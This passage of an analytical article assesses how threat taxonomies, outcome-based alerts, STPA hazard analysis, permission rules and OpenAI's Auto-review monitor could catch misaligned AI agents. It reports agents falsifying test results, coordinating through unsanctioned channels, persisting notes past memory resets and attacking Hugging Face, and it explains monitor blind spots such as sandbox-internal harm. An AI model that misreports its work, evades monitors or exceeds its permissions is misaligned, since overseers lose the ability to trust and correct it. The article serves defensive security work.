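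This reply is right in principle, but it depends heavily on the figure of one in 10,000. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the two risks are equally large. If it is one in a million, the risk from false reports is ten times as large as the other. Nobody has measured this probability, and a list of techniques doesn't help to estimate it. So the disagreement about forecasts is partly about how likely the severe cases are, and people who think an escape is quite likely will want more entries about it.

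### What observation can already supply

Some of the disputed entries no longer need to be forecasts. MITRE has been extending ATT&CK to cover AI based on reported attacks, as it usually does. MITRE says the October release added techniques that target or use AI. AI companies can supply more evidence of this kind. Anthropic used ATT&CK to classify the activity on each of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones more in how well they orchestrate an operation than in technical skill, and that shared frameworks will have to evolve as fast as the attacks.

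Those accounts belonged to people who were misusing AI, so they don't help much with misaligned agents. The Hugging Face attack is more useful because it happened outside the laboratory, it had a real victim, and both companies published detailed reports on it. MITRE could reasonably accept it as evidence for an entry on agents that coordinate through a channel nobody gave them for that purpose, if it were willing to count an agent as an adversary. The Replit case might support an entry for fabricated results in the same way. Forecasts would then be needed mainly for severe behaviour that nobody has seen, such as a network of copies that survives attempts to shut it down.

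ATLAS's labels are a good precedent for these. They let MITRE publish a technique that only researchers have tried, without implying that attackers use it. An extension for misaligned agents would need to separate at least two facts: whether agents can do something, and whether any agent has done it without being instructed to. The matrix's present labels rank a technique that an agent performed on request in a laboratory above one that agents have partly carried out by themselves in a real attack. Security teams should probably rank the second technique higher.

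Labels only help if people keep them when they use the list. A coverage map that gives Proposed and Full techniques the same green cell hides the difference. Vendors who want a high coverage figure would have little reason to distinguish them, so whoever publishes the extension should probably count the Proposed techniques, which are forecasts, separately.

### How to test an extension

It is easy to write a taxonomy that describes the incidents its author had in mind, so a fairer test would use incidents that played no part in building it. The publisher would freeze a version of the extension, and independent analysts would map later incidents to it. The Hugging Face attack would be a suitable case for the rogue-agent matrix, whose ratings evidently don't reflect it.

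Before any mapping, somebody else should divide each incident into steps. Otherwise the analysts might start from different accounts of what happened, as Elastic and Deepwatch did, and the test would confuse disagreement about the facts with disagreement about the labels. Two analysts would then work separately through the same steps and choose an entry for each, or record that none fits. With 100 steps, the result might look like this:

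| The two analysts' choices | Steps |
|---|---|
| Both choose the same entry | 60 |
| They choose different entries | 15 |
| One chooses an entry and the other finds none | 15 |
| Both find none | 10 |

Descriptive coverage is 90 per cent if one analyst's label is enough, but only 60 per cent if both analysts have to choose the same entry. The stricter figure is better for judging an extension, because vendors already disagree so often about ATT&CK's own labels that some analyst will find an entry for almost any step.

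The analysts agree on 70 of the 100 steps, including the ten for which neither found an entry. Some of that agreement could be luck, especially if a few popular entries account for most of the choices. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of steps on which the analysts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each analyst uses each entry. If p_o is 0.7 and p_e is 0.2, kappa is (0.7 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

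Another pair of analysts should map the same steps with ATT&CK alone. The extension is worth having if it leaves clearly fewer steps unmapped and the analysts who use it agree with each other about as well as the pair using ATT&CK alone. If it reduces the unmapped steps from 30 to 10 but kappa falls from 0.6 to 0.3, it has mostly added vague entries that people interpret differently.

High coverage and high agreement wouldn't be enough to make a taxonomy useful. A taxonomy with a single entry called Misbehaviour would cover every harmful step, and the analysts would never disagree, but no defender could use it. The test should therefore also include records of honest work, without telling the analysts which records are which. If they found Oversight Evasion in 30 of 50 harmful records and 25 of 50 honest ones, the analysts would be right in 55 per cent of the records where they used the entry,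 barely better than chance. They should see only what a defender would have had at the time, because hindsight makes a misleading sentence much easier to spot.

The choice of incidents matters as much as the statistics. METR's 44 cases would be a good start, but hacking cases would dominate a test that counted every step equally, since the Hugging Face attack alone involved thousands of actions. Scoring each incident separately and averaging the scores would be better. Few real cases of work sabotage are public, so some would probably have to be staged, for example by telling an agent to report on software with known faults.

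A test like this can't settle whether the forecasts are right. If no analyst uses the entry for dormant backup copies, the most likely reason is that no agent has yet been caught keeping any. Forecasters could attach a probability and a date to each forecast, such as a 10 per cent chance that somebody documents a case by the end of 2028. After a few dozen such forecasts had come due, security teams could check whether about one in ten of those rated at 10 per cent had come true, and use the result to decide how much of their budget to spend on the remaining forecasts.

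## Would watching outcomes and permissions work better than listing techniques?

A new ATT&CK entry could give the coding agent's false test report a name, but it wouldn't help the company notice that the report was false. Since a trusted agent uses many of an intruder's techniques in its ordinary work, some researchers and security vendors think defenders should focus less on an agent's techniques and more on the outcomes of its work, what it has the power to do and whether its work is correct.

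In the example, three tests fail, the agent reports that they passed, and the company releases faulty software. How a company could catch this depends on what it monitors.

### Alerts on protected results

Outcome-based detection raises an alert when a protected result occurs, such as secrets leaving a system, whatever technique produced it. Elastic recommends this approach in its guide to the Hugging Face attack, and picks out four outcomes that recur when agents attack:

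- a program that processes data or serves web pages opens a command shell or a download tool
- a program collects passwords or keys
- someone uses those passwords or keys in an unusual way
- a new or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination.

Elastic advises companies to keep these alerts on even when the program responsible is an approved agent. But the outcomes it watches for are not very different from techniques. Collecting passwords is a step towards harm, and ATT&CK has a whole tactic for it. A stricter version would watch only for the final result, for example by raising an alert whenever a design file reaches an outside address. An agent might find a new way to copy the file, but it would still have to send it out.

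For the false test report, the company could set an alert for any release of software that has failed its tests. This works if the test server keeps its own record of the results where the agent can't change it. The alert would then fire whether the agent lied, misread the output or looked at yesterday's results. If the agent's report is the only record, the company has nothing to check it against and probably won't learn of the problem until customers report it.

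Protected conditions can also lapse without anyone noticing, because companies change their systems all the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI recommended having AI agents continually try to break the conditions that a company's security depends on. One such condition might be that test machines can't reach the internet. Such testing could reveal a gap before a misaligned agent uses it, but somebody has to decide which conditions matter.

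### Starting from the loss

Safety engineers can make that decision with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed and that is common in industries such as aviation and rail. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn from rewards, explains that STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component is working properly. So analysts can use STPA without assuming that anyone is attacking.

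*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes STPA in four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Second, they map who or what controls each part of the system and what information those controllers get back. Third, they ask how each control action could be unsafe, and fourth, why that might happen.

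In the third step, analysts consider four possibilities for every action. Suppose the loss is that customers receive faulty software, and the action is a manager approving a release.

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The manager doesn't give it | An urgent fix waits because the agent wrongly reports a failure |
| The manager gives it when they shouldn't | The software failed its tests, but the agent reported a pass |
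| The manager gives it at the wrong time | The agent has not yet tested the latest change |
| It lasts too long | The agent changes the code again, and the old approval still counts |

The false test report is in the second row. In the final step, the analysts would ask why the manager approved faulty software and find that the agent was the manager's only source of information about the tests. The remedy is to send results straight from the test server to the release system. The company can make this change before anything goes wrong, without knowing whether the agent is dishonest.

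Mylius applied STPA to an AI company's research agent that could read secret code. One unsafe action in the analysis is the agent storing information in local files to preserve it through a memory reset. This is fairly close to what OpenAI's agents did the following year, when they left notes in the package service, although the agent in Mylius's analysis leaves notes for itself. ATT&CK still has no good entry for either behaviour. This is only one near match from a long list of possibilities, but it suggests that analysts can anticipate some agent behaviour before an incident occurs.

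In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to analyse a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They identified six losses and eight hazards. One unsafe action they list is stopping the agent only after it has done harm. This can happen even when the people in charge make the right decision, because the approval procedure is slow or a signal is delayed.

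They also used a related method to ask how controls that work as designed could weaken through everyday use. Exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more and more code to read. The same pressures affect all the controls, so the controls tend to weaken together.

These analyses identify what could happen but don't estimate how often it does. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and acknowledge that other analysts would probably produce a different list. They don't rank the hazards because that would require companies' internal data. There is some evidence that the method takes only modest staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have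 prevented at least four major incidents. But those incidents were reliability problems, and it remains to be seen whether STPA reduces harm from AI agents.

### From hazards to permissions

Software can enforce rules drawn from a hazard analysis. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a calendar. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. An alert on a technique would help little here, because nobody attacked the agent and sending such emails is its job.

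Doshi and colleagues would prevent this with a rule that private details of an event can't be emailed to anyone who isn't attending it. A separate program would check every action before the agent could take it. It would block some actions, require others, allow the safe ones and ask the user about the rest. They tested the idea in a mathematical model. Without the rules, software searching the model quickly found a sequence of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found no leaks among the sequences it checked, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

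This is a stronger guarantee than a detector that usually works can give, but so far it applies only to the model, and it depends on someone labelling the data correctly. Doshi and colleagues also limit the proposal to agents with narrow jobs, because it is hard to write precise rules for an agent that can do almost anything.

For the coding agent, a rule could block any release unless the test server had recorded a pass for exactly that version of the software. The rule can't verify the agent's report, but the release would no longer depend on that report.

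People often undermine permissions that get in their way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let its coding agent run any command beginning with "python", which covers a vast range of programs. Other users approved requests without fully understanding them. Carlucci and colleagues found a related gap in AI companies' published safety frameworks, which describe access controls but don't name anyone responsible for keeping the underlying policies up to date.

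### Checking the work

A company can also check the agent's work directly. Someone can rerun the tests on a machine the agent can't alter, a reviewer can read the code and the original results, and a third person can decide whether to release the software. Rerunning the tests would expose the false report almost at once. People who understood the work uncovered the xz Utils backdoor and much of the recorded insider fraud.

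These checks work only if they are independent of the agent, which can be hard to arrange. Carlucci and colleagues point out that if an agent writes tests as well as code, the company's standards will gradually reflect the agent's judgement. Rerunning a test that the agent has made too easy will produce the same misleading pass.

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that even a careful reviewer may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. It would probably help if reviewers read the code before the explanation and someone other than the agent wrote the most important tests.

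AI models can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI found that a model reviewing code caught a large share of serious faults with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. However, reducing the reviewer's computation hurt its performance more on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test also included only faults that people had already found, so it can't show how well the reviewer finds faults that people miss.

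*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on training a model to review code, also reports that a reviewer often doesn't know what the developer intended and can't see the full environment where the code will run. Even experienced engineers found it hard to judge whether the model's comments were correct. Checks are therefore much better at catching a false test result, which someone can expose by rerunning the test, than at catching an agent that recommends the worse of two designs.

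### OpenAI's reviewer test

OpenAI has also tested Auto-review, a second model that reviews an agent's actions while it works in Codex, the company's coding product. The agent can do routine things in a sandbox without approval. If it tries to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, such as contact a new website, Auto-review looks at the request and the conversation so far, then approves or denies the request.

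Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and did not go to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of dangerous actions by overeager agents and 99.3 per cent of dangerous actions by agents following instructions planted by an outsider.

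After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of some of the agents involved. It reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. This could well have been enough, because the agents took many dangerous actions and stopping an early one might have prevented the rest.

But this was a preliminary test by the company responsible for the incident, on cases it already knew were harmful. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of runs or the number of harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged. A flag is useful only if it leads to action, and OpenAI's staff had dismissed a correct alert in June, though in OpenAI's products the reviewer can block an action without waiting for a person.

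The reviewer would almost certainly have missed the false test report. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, the reviewer evaluates an action only when the coding agent asks to cross a boundary, and the agent can run tests and write reports without crossing one. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as protection from scheming, partly because a model can do harm inside the sandbox.

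Developers can also read agents' written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable, according to tests the UK AI Security Institute described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Any detector, whether it looks for techniques or outcomes, has trouble if harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions, ten of which are harmful, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

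| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one alert in 1,100 is right. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs nearly 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work, to find nine harmful sessions. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of sessions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising d from 90 to 100 per cent would catch one more harmful session and leave the 10,000 false alarms. Cutting f from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would reduce the false alarms to about 100, so about one alert in 12 would be right.

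Rates that low seem possible. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the monitor, and none set off the most serious kind. Even if there were only ten million sessions, that would be one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions.

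It is much harder to know how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice. A monitor also can't catch anything where it isn't running. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal coding, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested.

The number of false alarms also determines how strictly a company can respond. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The rule is sensible if such alerts are rare, but a company with 10,000 false alarms would either pause work constantly or start ignoring the rule.

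Outcome-based alerts should have a much lower f if honest agents rarely produce the outcome, such as a design file reaching a stranger.

Checks on the work also help because they test for wrong results instead of bad intentions. Suppose agents report a wrong test result in 1,000 of the million sessions, nearly always by mistake. A check no more accurate than the detector would produce about 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about one in 12 would be right. Rerunning tests should be more accurate, although some tests fail at random. All 900 wrong reports that the check catches are worth correcting, even if the company never finds out which were deliberate.

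### Why defenders would still want a list

People who use taxonomies can reply that outcomes are often visible too late. An alert that secrets are leaving a system may give the company only seconds to stop them, and an alert that a database has been deleted can't prevent the loss. Detecting a technique can give an earlier warning. For example, OpenAI's June alert on a port sweep came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

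This is a good reason to keep alerts on techniques that an agent's job doesn't require. It is less persuasive for the false test report, which involves no suspicious technique at any stage. Watching outcomes also doesn't always mean waiting for damage, since a rule in the release system would act before customers were harmed.

Checking work is expensive, too. Rerunning every test could double the cost of testing, and human reviewers can't keep up indefinitely with agents that write code faster than people can read it. A company could instead rerun a random sample of tests. If it checks 5 per cent of test reports this way, it has only a 5 per cent chance of catching an agent that submits one false report. If the agent submits 50, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. A small sample will therefore probably catch an agent that misreports often, but a company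 should probably rerun all the tests before an important release, when a single false report could do serious harm.

Responders also need a shared vocabulary. An alert that customer data has left the system shows that something is wrong, but not which accounts to disable or where the agent may have left a way back in. To find that out, responders have to reconstruct the agent's steps, and established names for those steps make it easier to compare findings with another company. Elastic recommends outcome-based alerts but still maps the Hugging Face attack to ATT&CK and ATLAS.

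ATT&CK also gives risk analysts a standard way to divide a cyberattack into steps and estimate the probability of each one. Carlucci and colleagues say that no comparable framework exists for loss of control over AI. STPA isn't a substitute, because it identifies hazards without estimating their probabilities, and two teams may describe the same hazard differently.

OpenAI's own plans include a list of behaviours as well as better monitoring. It is writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.
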